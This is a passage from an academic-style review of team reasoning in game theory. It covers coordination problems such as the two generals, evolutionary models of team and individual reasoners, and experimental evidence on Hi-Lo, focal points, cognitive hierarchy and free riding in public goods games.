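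Sugden's mutually assured team reasoners are less well placed than circumspect ones if they have to get their assurance through such an exchange, because the last unanswered message leaves a gap in the chain of reasons to believe that their rule requires. Morris and Shin use a looser standard, *common p-belief*, which holds when everyone thinks something at least p likely, everyone thinks it at least p likely that everyone does, and so on without end. When the generals exchange confirmations, they never reach this for any p of one half or more, because each confirmation leaves its sender unsure whether it arrived. But if General 1 sends a single message and nobody confirms it, its arrival produces common p-belief with p equal to 1 − ε. General 2 knows that the enemy is weak, and General 1 is nearly certain that General 2 knows. With the payoffs above, both can then attack as individual reasoners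 so long as ε is below one third.

High common p-belief does not help individual reasoners when they choose from a continuous range of actions. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, two friends want to meet at the same point on a street, preferably near an open-air bar at one end if it is dry and near a restaurant at the other end if it is wet. One sees the weather, while the other has a forecast that is almost always right. When it is dry, the first chooses a point slightly closer to the restaurant in case his friend has the wrong forecast. His friend allows for this and moves a little too, and these adjustments stop only when both choose the same single spot in all weather. Here too a joint plan would do better. With Morris and Shin's payoffs, the pair averages 0 at the single spot, but 0.5 − 1.5ε if each goes to the bar or the restaurant according to his own information, where ε is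 now the chance of a wrong forecast.

Real people in the generals' position often attack. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, lists several experiments on close variants of the problem in which people attacked after a finite number of messages, and he thinks it would be bizarre to call them irrational. He attributes the conclusion that rational generals never attack to the assumption that they *commonly believe* each other to be rational, where a rational general attacks only if he believes that the other will. He constructs models in which both generals are rational and believe this of each other to any chosen finite depth, yet still attack. A little doubt about how far the other general's reasoning goes can therefore make cooperation possible again, even when the generals are unsure of each other's information.

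Strzalecki reaches a similar conclusion by limiting how many steps ahead people think. The least sophisticated players in his model attack regardless, and everyone else responds to players who think fewer steps ahead than they do. If people do not put too much weight on opponents just below their own level, there is some number of messages after which everyone attacks. This holds even if some players reason without limit, as long as they make up less than a third of the population. However, the result requires the least sophisticated players to be willing to attack, because if they always stay in camp, everyone else can too.

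Strzalecki describes an experiment, reported by Colin Camerer in 2003, in which every player who had seen six or more messages attacked in the early rounds. As the game went on, players required more messages before they would attack, and eventually more than the experiment allowed. They may have learned to think further ahead, or they may have come to expect others to do so. Either way, thinking further ahead doesn't help individual reasoners cooperate in this game, and it may be what stops them.

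### Which reasoners last?

Even when a group can cooperate despite its current free riders, their number may grow if free riding brings higher payoffs. *The long-term viability of team reasoning* (Amadae and Lempert, 2015) models a population of team reasoners and individual reasoners in which each type becomes more common when it earns more than the other. Players are paired at random, and each pair plays once. A share x of the games are Hi-Lo, and the rest are Prisoner's Dilemmas.

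In the Hi-Lo games, each player gets β if both choose high and 0 if both choose low, and loses γ if they fail to match. In the Prisoner's Dilemmas, a cooperator loses c to give her partner a larger benefit b. Team reasoners always choose high in Hi-Lo and cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemmas. Individual reasoners always defect in the Prisoner's Dilemmas. Individual reasoning does not determine a choice in Hi-Lo, so there they choose high with some probability h.

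Consider one individual reasoner among team reasoners. In each Prisoner's Dilemma he saves c and still receives b. In each Hi-Lo game he chooses low with probability 1 − h, which costs him β + γ because he loses γ where he could have gained β. The team reasoners keep him from spreading if his losses outweigh his savings, that is, if x(1 − h)(β + γ) > (1 − x)c. Solving for x gives Amadae and Lempert's condition:

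x > c / [(β + γ)(1 − h) + c].

The benefit b does not appear in this condition. Free riders receive it just as cooperators do, so increasing b does not protect cooperators.

The condition covers only rare intruders. If individual reasoners already make up a share p of the population, the outcome can depend on whether p is above or below a tipping share, at which both types earn the same:

p* = [(1 − h)(β + γ) + c − c/x] / [(1 − h)²(β + 2γ)].

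Individual reasoners take over above p*, and team reasoners take over below it. Amadae and Lempert illustrate the model with b = 2, c = 1, β = γ = 1 and h = 0.5. With these values, team reasoners can resist a small number of individual reasoners only if more than half of all games are Hi-Lo.

| Share of games that are Hi-Lo (x) | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | Individual reasoners take over |
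| 0.51 | Team reasoners win if individual reasoners start below 5% |
| 0.6 | Team reasoners win if individual reasoners start below 44% |
| 0.7 | Team reasoners win if individual reasoners start below 76% |
| 0.8 | Team reasoners take over |

A modest change in the kind of work a population does can therefore raise the share of individual reasoners it can tolerate from 5% to almost 50%.

The model's weak point is h, the probability that an individual reasoner chooses high in Hi-Lo. If individual reasoners always chose high, they would lose nothing in Hi-Lo and would drive out team reasoners under any mix that included some Prisoner's Dilemmas. In an experiment by Nicholas Bardsley that Gold and Sugden cite, 54 of 56 students chose high. Some of them may have been team reasoners, so this does not measure h directly. But if h were 0.96 and the other values stayed the same, Hi-Lo would have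 to make up about 93% of games for team reasoners to be safe.

Amadae and Lempert reply that real situations do not come with a table of payoffs, and that individual reasoners are more likely to misread them. A person who stays home, planning to steal his neighbour's catch, may think he is in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the theft leads to a fight that injures both, he was in a Hi-Lo game and would have done better to hunt. A team reasoner needs to see only that hunting together is best for the two of them. Errors like this would lower h. If h fell below one third, however, team reasoners could not displace individual reasoners who had settled on low, whatever the mix of games, because a newcomer who chose high would keep failing to match them.

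They also consider individual reasoners who adapt, becoming more likely to choose high as team reasoners become more common. When h = 1 − p and x = 0.7, the population can settle at a stable mix of both types, with individual reasoners making up a little over a fifth.

Team reasoners find it harder to compete with what Amadae and Lempert call a *flexible* reasoner, who reasons as a team in Hi-Lo and as an individual in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He coordinates perfectly and never gives up any of his own payoff to benefit others. Amadae and Lempert assume that switching between the two ways of reasoning takes mental effort, which lowers his payoff by kx(1 − x) per game on average. Team reasoners do better than he does only if x is above c/k. Since x cannot exceed 1, k has to be larger than c, and the effort of switching, spread over the Prisoner's Dilemmas he plays, must lower his payoff more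 than cooperating in them would. Switching is unlikely to take that much effort for a person, and even less likely to for a computer program that can recognise which game it is in.

Circumspect team reasoners can defend themselves better if a lone cooperator leaves the pair worse off than joint defection, because they then stop cooperating when individual reasoners become too common. In one of Amadae and Lempert's examples, joint cooperation is worth 1 to each player, joint defection is worth 0, and a lone cooperator loses 3 while her partner gains 2. The team reasoners cooperate as long as individual reasoners make up less than half of the population. While they cooperate, individual reasoners exploit them and multiply. Once individual reasoners exceed half, the team reasoners defect too. They then lose nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma and still do better in Hi-Lo, so their numbers recover.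 The population in this example keeps moving back and forth around one half, so the team reasoners avoid extinction but cooperate only some of the time.

### Meeting and recognising one's own kind

Free riders do so well in this model partly because they meet team reasoners as often as anyone else does. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) measure departures from such random matching with an *index of assortativity*, σ. It is the probability that a member of the common type meets another of that type, minus the probability that a rare newcomer meets one. It is 0 when pairs form at random and one half when siblings interact.

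In Amadae and Lempert's Prisoner's Dilemma, a rare individual reasoner would meet another individual reasoner with probability σ and get nothing, and would otherwise meet a team reasoner and get b. Team reasoners would nearly always meet each other and get b − c. They would do better than the individual reasoner if σ is above c/b, even without any Hi-Lo games. If b is 2 and c is 1, that threshold is one half. The benefit b matters this time because free riders no longer receive it as often as cooperators do.

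Alger and Weibull ask more generally which preferences evolution favours when people cannot see each other's type. They consider people who put some weight, κ, on the payoff they would get if their partner did the same as they do, and the rest on the payoff they actually get. The stable weight equals σ. In the Prisoner's Dilemma just described, such a person cooperates if κ is above c/b. In the earlier Hi-Lo game, with payoffs of 2 and 1, she chooses high whatever she expects her partner to do if κ is above one half. She therefore often acts like a team reasoner, but she considers only what would happen if both players did the same thing, whereas a team's plan can give its members different jobs.

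In Alger and Weibull's model, σ is 0 when pairs form at random, and pure selfishness wins. Amadae and Lempert find that team reasoning can survive random pairing, and h again explains the difference. Alger and Weibull's players respond optimally to the population around them, so a selfish newcomer among people who always choose high would also choose high. In the simplest version of Amadae and Lempert's model, team reasoning survives random pairing only because individual reasoners keep making mistakes they could learn to avoid.

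If agents can recognise free riders, cooperation can survive even when they can't avoid meeting them. Wang and Wu (2023), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, summarise earlier work by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya on people who meet at random. In that work, only outcomes that are efficient for the pair survive when everyone can see everyone else's preferences, while self-interested behaviour survives when nobody can. The first finding still holds if recognition is slightly less than perfect, and the second if it is slightly better than none.

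Suppose that every game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs a player c = 1 and gives the other player b = 2. Team reasoners cooperate only with players they take to be team reasoners, and they judge correctly with probability q. When two team reasoners meet, each gets q(b − c) on average, while a rare free rider gets (1 − q)b from team reasoners who misjudge him. The team reasoners do better if q is above b/(2b − c), which is two thirds. They can therefore be wrong almost a third of the time and still do better, unless free riders learn to look more trustworthy, as an adversary would have every reason to do.

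People can also choose their partners and leave those who treat them badly. Wang and Wu model a population in which any two people can pair up if both would gain by it. Selfish people may do poorly because they can get stuck in inefficient play with each other. People who care only about the pair's total payoff are vulnerable because they will accept a very small share of it. Team reasoners who take U to be the average payoff face the same danger.

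Two kinds of preference avoid both problems when types are visible. People with the first kind insist on an efficient outcome, then try to take as large a share of it as they can. If they get too little, they leave and find someone like themselves to share with equally. People with the second kind, which Wang and Wu call *parochial*, care only about interactions with their own type, where they maximise the total payoff.

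When types are hidden, people can see only each other's labels, such as membership of a group, and know how common each type is among those who carry a given label. Only the parochial kind then keeps its advantage. Someone of the first kind who is doing badly with her current partner may stay, because a prospective partner who looks like her might treat her worse. A parochial person gets nothing she values from outsiders, so she risks nothing by leaving. Wang and Wu show that in every stable outcome people pair up only with others who have the same label. Jonathan Newton reached a related result in 2017 by letting the degree of assortativity evolve in Alger and Weibull's model. Wang and Wu report his finding that fully moral preferences can prevail if their holders also favour their own kind as partners.

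In the terms used earlier, parochial people act for the good of T, the members who reason as they do, and disregard the rest of S. Regan's cooperators, who work for everyone's good, are the least likely to last under these conditions. However, much of parochial people's success depends on Wang and Wu's assumptions that anyone can find a new partner without penalty and that beliefs about what each label means are correct. A member who must work with whoever the task assigns her has neither advantage.

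## Do people reason as a team?

The calculations so far assume that ω is known. To estimate it for real people, researchers need a game in which team reasoners choose differently from everyone else. The Prisoner's Dilemma is poorly suited to this because strong altruists also cooperate, as do milder altruists who expect their partners to cooperate.

Gold explains why experimenters can't isolate team reasoning by encouraging some players to identify with their group and seeing whether they cooperate more. People who identify with a group also tend to like its members more and expect more cooperation from them, so any rise in cooperation could come from affection or optimism instead. Public goods experiments, in which members are tempted to free-ride, have the same limitation.

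Researchers have therefore turned to coordination games such as Hi-Lo, where altruism makes no difference and nobody can dispute what is best for the pair. But as Gold notes, people are too good at Hi-Lo. In the experiment mentioned earlier, from *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010), all but two of the students chose high. Stronger group identification can hardly raise that figure, and team reasoning is not the only theory that predicts it.

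### A rival theory

*Cognitive hierarchy theory* assumes that everyone reasons as an individual, but to different depths. Players at level 0 choose without considering what the other player will do, usually at random, and players at each higher level choose the best reply to those at lower levels. (In a close variant called level-k theory, they reply only to the level immediately below.)

In Hi-Lo, a level-1 player chooses high because it has the higher expected payoff against an opponent who chooses at random. A level-2 player expects this and also chooses high. Perfectly rational players could not reason this way, but real people might.

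The two theories differ on one of Thomas Schelling's games. *Testing team reasoning* (Thom, Afzal and Gold, 2022) presents it as a choice of cards. Each player sees the same four cards, three showing 10 and one showing 9. Each card has a different pattern on its back, which the players cannot see, and the experimenter shuffles the cards separately for each player. If both players pick the same card, each wins the number on it. Otherwise they win nothing.

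| Average winnings | Other player picks any card at random | Other player picks a 10 at random | Both players follow this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pick a 10** | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| **Pick the 9** | 2.25 | 0 | 9 |

A level-1 player expects the other player to choose at random and picks a 10, because its expected payoff is 2.5, compared with 2.25 for the 9. A level-2 player expects the other player to pick a 10 and does the same. Team reasoners compare the rules that both players could follow (last column) and pick the 9.

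### Harder coordination games

Bardsley and colleagues ran two experiments with games of this kind, one in Amsterdam and one in Nottingham. In a typical game, four options paid 10 and a fifth paid 9, and the labels did not help players tell the 10s apart. *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017) reports that large majorities in Amsterdam chose as team reasoning predicts. In Nottingham, players chose all the options about equally often, which neither team reasoning nor cognitive hierarchy theory predicts. Bardsley and colleagues conclude that one of their experiments strongly supports team reasoning and the other supports cognitive hierarchy theory.

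The difference may come from the other tasks in each session. In both cities, players also faced games in which every option paid the same, so they had to use the labels to choose the same option. In Amsterdam, the label that stood out was the odd one out, which may have helped players notice that the 9 was the odd one out among the payoffs. If so, the number of people who choose as team reasoners can depend on the other tasks they do in the same session.

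The way people use labels is some evidence that they reason as a team. Someone asked to pick a face would presumably favour a smiling one over a sad one. But when two players have to choose the same label, the only label with unpleasant associations often works well, because both can find it. Faillo and colleagues take this to mean that players look for a solution that is good "for us", although they note that other researchers have tried to reconcile the evidence with level-k theory.

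Bacharach and Guerra used labels to make Hi-Lo harder. The main rival to team reasoning was the theory that people choose high because its payoff stands out. An experimenter can test this by making low stand out more. For example, the options could be named after flowers, with low called "rose", and players told that most people in earlier experiments chose "rose". If enough players then choose low, the experimenter can see whether group identification brings them back to high. Bacharach and Guerra ran only a small pilot of this design, which Gold considers modest support for team reasoning.

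Bardsley and Aljaž Ule (2017) tested the theories in *Focal Points Revisited*, using games in which players who fail to match can still receive something. They set these payoffs so that level-k reasoners would miss the best outcome for the pair. Faillo and colleagues count the results as support for team reasoning.

### Charity and poker

Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008), in *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, gave 81 people, mostly undergraduates, games with a single Nash equilibrium and another outcome that was better for both players.

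In the first experiment, each game came with a story, and each option assigned some money to the player and some to her partner. In a story about collecting for charity, the best option for the pair gave the player £5 and her partner £6, while the best option for the player gave her £6 and her partner £4. In a story about a prize draw, the best option for the pair was the same, but the best option for the player gave her £6 and her partner £2.

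| Story | Chose the option best for the pair | Chose the option best for herself |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting for charity | 59% | 35% |
| Campaigning against a crop trial | 49% | 36% |
| Prize draw | 23% | 54% |
| Online poker | 22% | 59% |

Putting the pair first cost the player £1 in both the charity story and the prize draw. Her partner gained £2 in the charity story and £4 in the prize draw, yet far fewer people put the pair first in the prize draw. The story therefore mattered more than the payoffs, even though the players knew they would keep the money themselves either way.

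These choices are better evidence of framing than of team reasoning. The amount a player's choice gave her partner did not depend on what he chose. So in the charity story, anyone who valued her partner's money at more than half as much as her own would have put the pair first, whatever she expected him to do.

The second experiment gave the same people five games without stories. Each player chose C, D or E. The pair did best if both chose C, but the only Nash equilibrium was for both to choose E. The last column below, derived from the payoffs, shows the best reply to a random opponent.

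| Game | Chose C | Chose D | Chose E | Level 1's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 32% | 15% | D |
| 2 | 57% | 4% | 40% | E |
| 3 | 56% | 40% | 5% | C or D |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 7% | C |
| 5 | 54% | 0% | 46% | E |

More than half of the players chose C in every game, although its lead over E was not statistically significant in Games 2 and 5. Sugden objected that many of them may have been reasoning at level 0 or level 1 of the cognitive hierarchy. The table partly supports this objection. C was by far the most popular in Game 4, the only game in which level-1 players would also clearly choose it, and the second most common choice in Games 1, 2 and 5 was the one level-1 players would make.

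Gold writes that cognitive hierarchy theory would also predict the players' behaviour, but the theory cannot explain why 54% chose C in Game 5. In that game, E pays more than C whatever the other player does, so nobody above level 0 should choose C. Players at level 0 would choose D as often as C, but nobody chose D.

However, Game 5 is a Prisoner's Dilemma with an extra option, so altruism and optimism could again explain the choices. If a player expects her partner to choose C and values her partner's money more than a third as much as her own, she should choose C too. About 80% of those who chose C expected their partner to do the same. Colman and colleagues see these expectations as a sign of team reasoning, but optimistic altruists would have them too.

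### When one player gets more

Faillo and colleagues also studied pure coordination, but with unequal payoffs. They had 126 students in Trento play 18 games without learning any results until the end. In each game, both players chose one of three circles and won money only if they chose the same one. Two circles had mirrored payoffs. For example, one paid €10 to the first player and €9 to the second, and the other paid the reverse. The third circle had different payoffs.

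Players had no good way to agree on one of the two mirror images, so if both picked from those two, they would match only about half the time. The third circle was always the best choice for the pair, even when it paid a little less. Team reasoning predicts that everyone will choose the third circle, while level-k theory predicts that nobody above level 0 will do so in the five games below.

| Payoffs in the mirror-image circles | Payoffs in the third circle | Chose the third circle |
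|---|---|---|
| 10, 9 and 9, 10 | 9, 8 | 6% |
| 10, 9 and 9, 10 | 9, 9 | 69% |
| 10, 10 and 10, 10 | 9, 9 | 14% |
| 12, 9 and 9, 12 | 11, 10 | 69% |
| 11, 9 and 9, 11 | 10, 10 | 89% |

Across all 18 games, the share who chose the third circle ranged from 1.6% to 97.6%. An extra €1 for one player raised the share from 6% to 69%, because it made the third circle the only one that paid both players equally. Faillo and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to reason as a team when the best option for the pair treats both players equally, and less likely to when both of the other circles look better, as in the third row. Van Elten and Penczynski's study of messages between players in similar games may explain why. Very few of the messages mentioned that it is hard to agree on one of two identical options.

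The individualistic theory is unconvincing even if players dislike inequality. In the second row, a level-1 player would choose the third circle only if she preferred €9 each to €10 for herself and €9 for her partner, which means giving up €1 without making him better off. Players were probably looking for a circle that both could find, but they need not have worked out which plan has the highest U. If they had, they would have chosen the third circle in the first row too.

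The great majority of the students followed team reasoning in some games and level-k theory in others, and fewer than a tenth may have reasoned as a team throughout. This fits Smerilli's view that the same person can move between the individual and team perspectives.

### Does identifying with the group help?

Team reasoning, unlike cognitive hierarchy theory, predicts that people who identify more with their partner will coordinate differently. Thom and colleagues tested this with card games like Schelling's. To measure identification, they asked players which of seven increasingly overlapping pairs of circles best showed how close they felt to their partner.

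The first experiment had 632 participants, British or American students who played online with strangers. Half of them read a passage full of words like "we" and "our", played with someone who shared their nationality and their preferred US presidential candidate, and shared one die roll that could treble both players' winnings. The other half read a passage with "they" and "their" instead, learned nothing about their partners, and had separate die rolls. These differences had no detectable effect on how close players felt, and both groups chose as team reasoners would in about 5 of 10 games.

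Even so, players who felt closer to their partners made more of these choices. The correlation was weak (0.18) and accounted for about 3% of the variation between players. Players also reported their closeness after playing, so how they played may have affected how close they felt.

In the second experiment, 220 people came to a laboratory with a friend, and the experimenters paired them with either that friend or a stranger. Friends felt much closer to each other than strangers did, with average ratings of 4.5 and 2.2 on the seven-point scale. Yet friends chose as team reasoners no more often than strangers, and both groups did so in about 10 of 20 games. Closeness correlated with these choices among strangers (0.25) but not among friends. Thom and colleagues suggest that friends used what they knew about each other to predict each other's choices. The friends were not very good at this,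 and their choices matched no more often than those of strangers.

One game separates team reasoning from picking whatever stands out. Its six cards showed 10, 10, 10, 9, 9 and 1. On average, two players who both pick a 10 win 3.3, two who both pick a 9 win 4.5, and two who both pick the 1 win 1. Players who picked a 9, the team-reasoning choice, reported an average closeness of 4.0, compared with 3.3 for those who picked a 10 and 2.9 for those who picked the 1.

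Players in the "we" half of the first experiment thought their partners were more similar to themselves, but this made no difference to their choices. That is evidence against another possible explanation, that people expect a similar partner to choose as they do.

Thom and colleagues also used players' overall patterns of choices to class 40% of the online players as team reasoners, along with 46% of those who played with strangers in the laboratory and 21% of those who played with friends. The gap between friends and strangers is hard to interpret because the researchers sorted the two groups separately, and both made about the same number of team-reasoning choices on average.

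### Can we put a number on ω?

These percentages might look like estimates of ω, but they count choices, and a choice also depends on what a player expects of others. Take the game with payoffs of 10, 10 and 9, in which only 14% of the Trento students chose the 9. Suppose that everyone who does not reason as a team picks one of the 10s at random. If team reasoners pick the 9, two of them win 9 each when they meet, a mixed pair wins nothing, and a pair with no team reasoner wins 5 on average. The expected value of this plan is

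9ω² + 5(1 − ω)².

If team reasoners also pick a 10 at random, every pair wins 5 on average. Picking the 9 is better only if ω is above 5/7, or about 0.71. A circumspect team reasoner who thinks that 60% of people reason as she does should therefore pick a 10, and an observer would take her for an individual reasoner. The 14% is therefore compatible with very few people being team reasoners, or with many being team reasoners who doubt that enough others are.

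Researchers could make the opposite error in ordinary Hi-Lo and see team reasoning where players reasoned individually. In that game 96% chose high, but individual reasoners at level 1 would have done so too. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to measure players' expectations and their way of reasoning separately, but most of these experiments recorded mainly choices.

The best evidence that some people reason as a team comes from the Amsterdam and Trento games, where large majorities made choices that neither altruism nor cognitive hierarchy theory explains well. But small changes to the payoffs or the accompanying tasks led most people to choose differently. No study has found a value of ω that holds from one task to the next, so a circumspect team reasoner has to judge how the others see the task they share.

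## How much do a few free riders damage cooperation among people?

Economists have studied free riders mostly with the public goods game, in which group members pay into a shared pot that benefits everyone, but each gains most by paying nothing. These experiments measure cooperation, not team reasoning. They still show how groups fare when some members free-ride, and we can compare people's choices with the choices each version of team reasoning implies.

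### The standard game

In the usual version, four people each receive 20 tokens and privately decide how many to put into the pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and shares it equally, so each token contributed returns 0.4 to every member. Whoever contributes a token loses 0.6, while the group as a whole gains 0.6.

| Number who contribute all 20 | Payoff to each contributor | Payoff to each free rider | Average |
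|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 32 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 29 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 26 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 23 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 20 |

Restricted and circumspect team reasoners should contribute everything if the team payoff function U is the average payoff, however many others free-ride, because each extra contributor raises that average by 3. Sugden's condition of mutual benefit is stricter. Three contributors get 24 each, more than the 20 each could guarantee herself, so three members who trust one another can carry on despite one free rider, as two of the drivers did in the snowdrift. Two contributors get only 16 each and would do better to stop.

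Real groups usually start by contributing a little under half of their tokens and then give less and less. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Good Experiments*, had 140 students in Zurich play ten rounds, regrouping them each round so that nobody could build a reputation. The average contribution was 8 tokens in the first round and declined in all six sessions. A linear fit puts it at about 2 tokens in the last round.

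### Why contributions fall

To find out why, Fischbacher and Gächter used a method they had introduced with Ernst Fehr in 2001. Each student filled in a table stating how many tokens she would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. One randomly chosen member of each group then had to contribute what her table stated, for real money, so the students had a reason to fill it in honestly.

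By this measure, 55% of the 140 students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, and 23% were free riders, who gave nothing however much others gave. Another 12% gave more as others gave more, but only up to a point, after which they gave less. The remaining 10% followed no clear pattern. Most of the conditional cooperators did not fully match what others gave, and only 13 students matched it exactly.

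Fischbacher and Gächter explain the decline as follows:

1. People guess what the others will contribute, and on average they contribute less than that.
2. They then see that the others gave less than they had expected.
3. They lower their expectations, though only part of the way.
4. In the next round they again contribute less than they expect of others, and the cycle repeats.

In simulations where everyone contributed exactly what they expected others to contribute, contributions stayed close to 8. When the simulated players used the students' own tables, contributions fell much as they had in the experiment. Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that contributions would fall even without free riders, who only speed up the decline.

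Their figures also allow a rough estimate of the damage free riders do. On average, the students' tables amount to contributing 0.96 tokens plus 0.425 for each token the others give, and a population that follows this rule settles at about 1.7 tokens. Without the free riders' zeros, the rule would be 1.24 tokens plus 0.55 for each token the others give, which settles at about 2.8. If everyone who remained followed that rule, removing all the free riders would prevent about one token of the six-token fall in the average contribution.

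Exact matching would leave a group more exposed to free riders. Suppose that three members each contribute what the rest of their group gave on average in the previous round, while the fourth always gives nothing. If the three start at 20 tokens, they give 13.3 in the second round, 8.9 in the third and about half a token in the tenth. Without the free rider, they would have stayed at 20. They would also have done better to ignore him and keep giving 20, which would have earned them 24 each. One free rider can therefore do great damage when the others respond to a low average by giving less, even if the group could do well despite him.

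Restricted team reasoners who wanted the highest average payoff would have written 20 in every row of the table. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, classed only 2.7% of their 148 participants as giving a high amount whatever the others gave. This counts against a theory in which many people reason as a team, aim for the highest average and keep doing so when others free-ride. Conditional cooperation is closer to Sugden's view that people do their part when others do theirs. The 2.7% is not an estimate of ω, because the participants may have had a different goal for the group, and a row in which the others contribute nothing may stop someone from seeing the group as "us".

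### Are players only learning the game?

A competing explanation is that most contributors are self-interested people who have misunderstood the game, and contributions fall as they learn that giving lowers their own earnings. Ordinary experiments cannot easily distinguish this explanation from conditional cooperation, because players usually see both what others gave and what they themselves earned.

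In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) separated information about contributions from information about earnings. They put 616 people in Lausanne into fixed groups of four for nine rounds. Some groups saw only their members' contributions, some saw only their own earnings, some saw both and some saw neither.

| What players saw after each round | Change in contributions per round (percentage points) | Share of groups with a significant decline |
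|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.1 | 24% |
| Others' contributions | −1.9 | 36% |
| Own earnings | −3.6 | 70% |
| Both | −3.4 | 65% |

Contributions fell from 49% of tokens to 18% in groups that saw only their earnings, and from 47% to 29% in groups that saw only contributions. Showing players their earnings as well as contributions nearly doubled the rate of decline, even though it should have made no difference to anyone who understood the game, because players could work out their own earnings from what the others had given.

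Before the main game, each participant also played one round with three computers that contributed at random. No other person could benefit from these contributions, yet 82% of participants contributed something, and the average contribution was 41%. Only a quarter correctly answered that a player's most profitable contribution in a single round does not depend on what the others give. Asked what had motivated them when they played with people, 54% chose making as much money as possible for themselves, 28% chose avoiding unequal outcomes, and 12% chose making the group as much money as possible even at their own expense.

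That last answer is the closest to a team's goal, but it describes the person's motive, not how they reasoned. The computer round casts more doubt on treating contributions as a sign of good will, because people gave almost as much to computers as they first gave to each other.

The evidence against conditional cooperation is weaker. Burton-Chellew and Guérin call the effect of seeing others' contributions negligible, but they had only 21 groups that could not see them. Their 95% confidence interval includes a large effect, with contributions falling up to 2.2 percentage points per round faster when players see what others give. James Andreoni also reported in 1988 that contributions went up again when he restarted the game. Learning alone does not easily explain this, because players who had learned that giving loses them money should have continued to give little.

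Fallucchi and colleagues tested whether people who match others understand what they are doing. They focused on strong conditional cooperators, who match the others' average contribution almost one for one. These people made up 38.8% of participants in earlier studies and 27% in this one. Everyone was given the standard game and three variants. In one variant, a player earned the most by contributing 7 tokens, whatever the others did. If the others gave 3, matching them would have left both the player and the rest of the group worse off than giving 7. Someone who copied others out of confusion would have given 3 anyway. The typical strong conditional cooperator gave about 7 when the others gave less than that, and matched them when they gave more.

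Fallucchi and colleagues conclude that most people in this group understand the incentives and follow a social norm. They had labelled every token with what it would earn in each place, so their participants may have understood the game better than participants in most experiments. Together with the Swiss results, this suggests that a substantial minority really are conditional cooperators, but that many early contributions in an ordinary experiment come from people who do not yet understand the game. Those people were not team reasoners, so the group does not lose any when they stop contributing.

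### Bad apples and steady contributors

In randomly formed groups, an experimenter cannot easily tell how much damage each free rider does. In *One bad apple?*, de Oliveira, Croson and Eckel (2014) therefore identified people's types beforehand and then controlled who played with whom. According to a 2009 draft by de Oliveira and colleagues, they invited back only selfish people and conditional cooperators, 102 in all, and put them into groups of three with zero to three selfish members. Each group stayed together for 15 rounds.

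Groups with more selfish members earned less because the selfish members contributed less and also led the conditional cooperators to contribute less. The second effect grew with the number of selfish members.

Half of the groups knew their mix of types, but this made no difference to the results in the published study. On Sugden's account, such information should matter because team reasoners need assurance about one another. However, the study only partly tests this, because a conditional cooperator may match others' contributions without reasoning as a team.

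A few uncooperative members may also influence a group more than the same number of cooperative members do, according to evidence cited by Kerr, Rumble and colleagues (2009) in *How many bad apples does it take to spoil the whole barrel?*

A steady contributor can still make a large difference to people who match what others give. If one member of a group of four always gives 20 tokens, and each of the other three gives the average of what the rest of the group gave, the three matchers' contributions will rise toward 20 wherever they start. If a free rider who gives nothing replaces one of the matchers, the remaining two will settle at 10 tokens each.

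In four studies published in 2008, Mark Weber and Keith Murnighan found that some people steady cooperation by contributing every time. Others in their groups contribute more as a result, and the consistent contributors often gain from it themselves. Weber and Murnighan think these people change what the rest of the group regards as normal. In a public goods game, a consistent contributor acts just like a circumspect team reasoner who wants the highest average payoff, although she may simply be generous.

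Andrew Mao and colleagues reported in 2017 on 94 people who played up to 400 Prisoner's Dilemmas of ten rounds each over twenty weekdays. At first, players defected earlier from one game to the next, but this trend stopped after about a week. About 40% of the players were what Mao and colleagues call resilient cooperators, who did not follow the trend even though cooperating lowered their payoffs. Their model predicts that a large enough minority of such people can permanently stop cooperation from unravelling among self-interested players. This result is more hopeful than those of most public goods experiments, but the games differ in an important way. A player with a single partner can stop cooperating with a defector without hurting anyone else, while someone who gives less in a public goods game because of one free rider also hurts the other contributors.

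### Putting cooperators together

If free riders make conditional cooperators contribute less, cooperators should do better among themselves. Gächter and Thöni (2005), in *Social Learning and Voluntary Cooperation Among Like-Minded People*, tested this with students in St. Gallen. The students first played a single round in groups of three, without knowing it would affect what came next. Gächter and Thöni ranked them by how much they had given and put the top three together, then the next three, and so on. They told each student how they had formed the groups and what the student's new partners had contributed. The new groups then played ten rounds.

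| Average contribution out of 20 | Sorted groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|
| Most cooperative third of groups | 18.4 | 14.1 |
| Middle third | 15.0 | 9.7 |
| All groups | 13.9 | 9.5 |

The comparison favors the random groups, because Gächter and Thöni selected the most cooperative third of them after seeing how they had played. The sorted groups still gave over 4 tokens more, and at least half of their members contributed all 20 tokens in the final round, when contributing could no longer encourage future cooperation.

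The middle groups, which had started with moderate contributions, gave much more once they knew that strong free riders were in other groups. Gächter and Thöni suggest that many people are willing to cooperate but want to see how others behave first. Such people would look like weak cooperators in a randomly formed group.

The least cooperative students had given an average of 0.8 tokens in the single round. When grouped together, they averaged about 8 over the ten rounds but gave almost nothing in the last. An observer of the first nine rounds could have mistaken them for moderately loyal team members. They may have realised that they had no cooperators to exploit and could earn more only by cooperating with each other for a while.

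Gächter and Thöni cite Sugden's theory of team reasoning as a reason to expect cooperation among people who know they are with other team players. The result fits mutually assured team reasoning well, because the sorting gave the top groups evidence about one another. But conditional cooperation predicts it equally well, and people could have given a lot in the first round because they were altruistic or confused. It is also unclear how much the result depended on telling people about the sorting. Anna Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues regrouped players by their contributions without telling them, and Gächter and Thöni take an early version of that work as a sign that secret sorting can raise cooperation too. Perhaps people get enough assurance from watching what their partners do.

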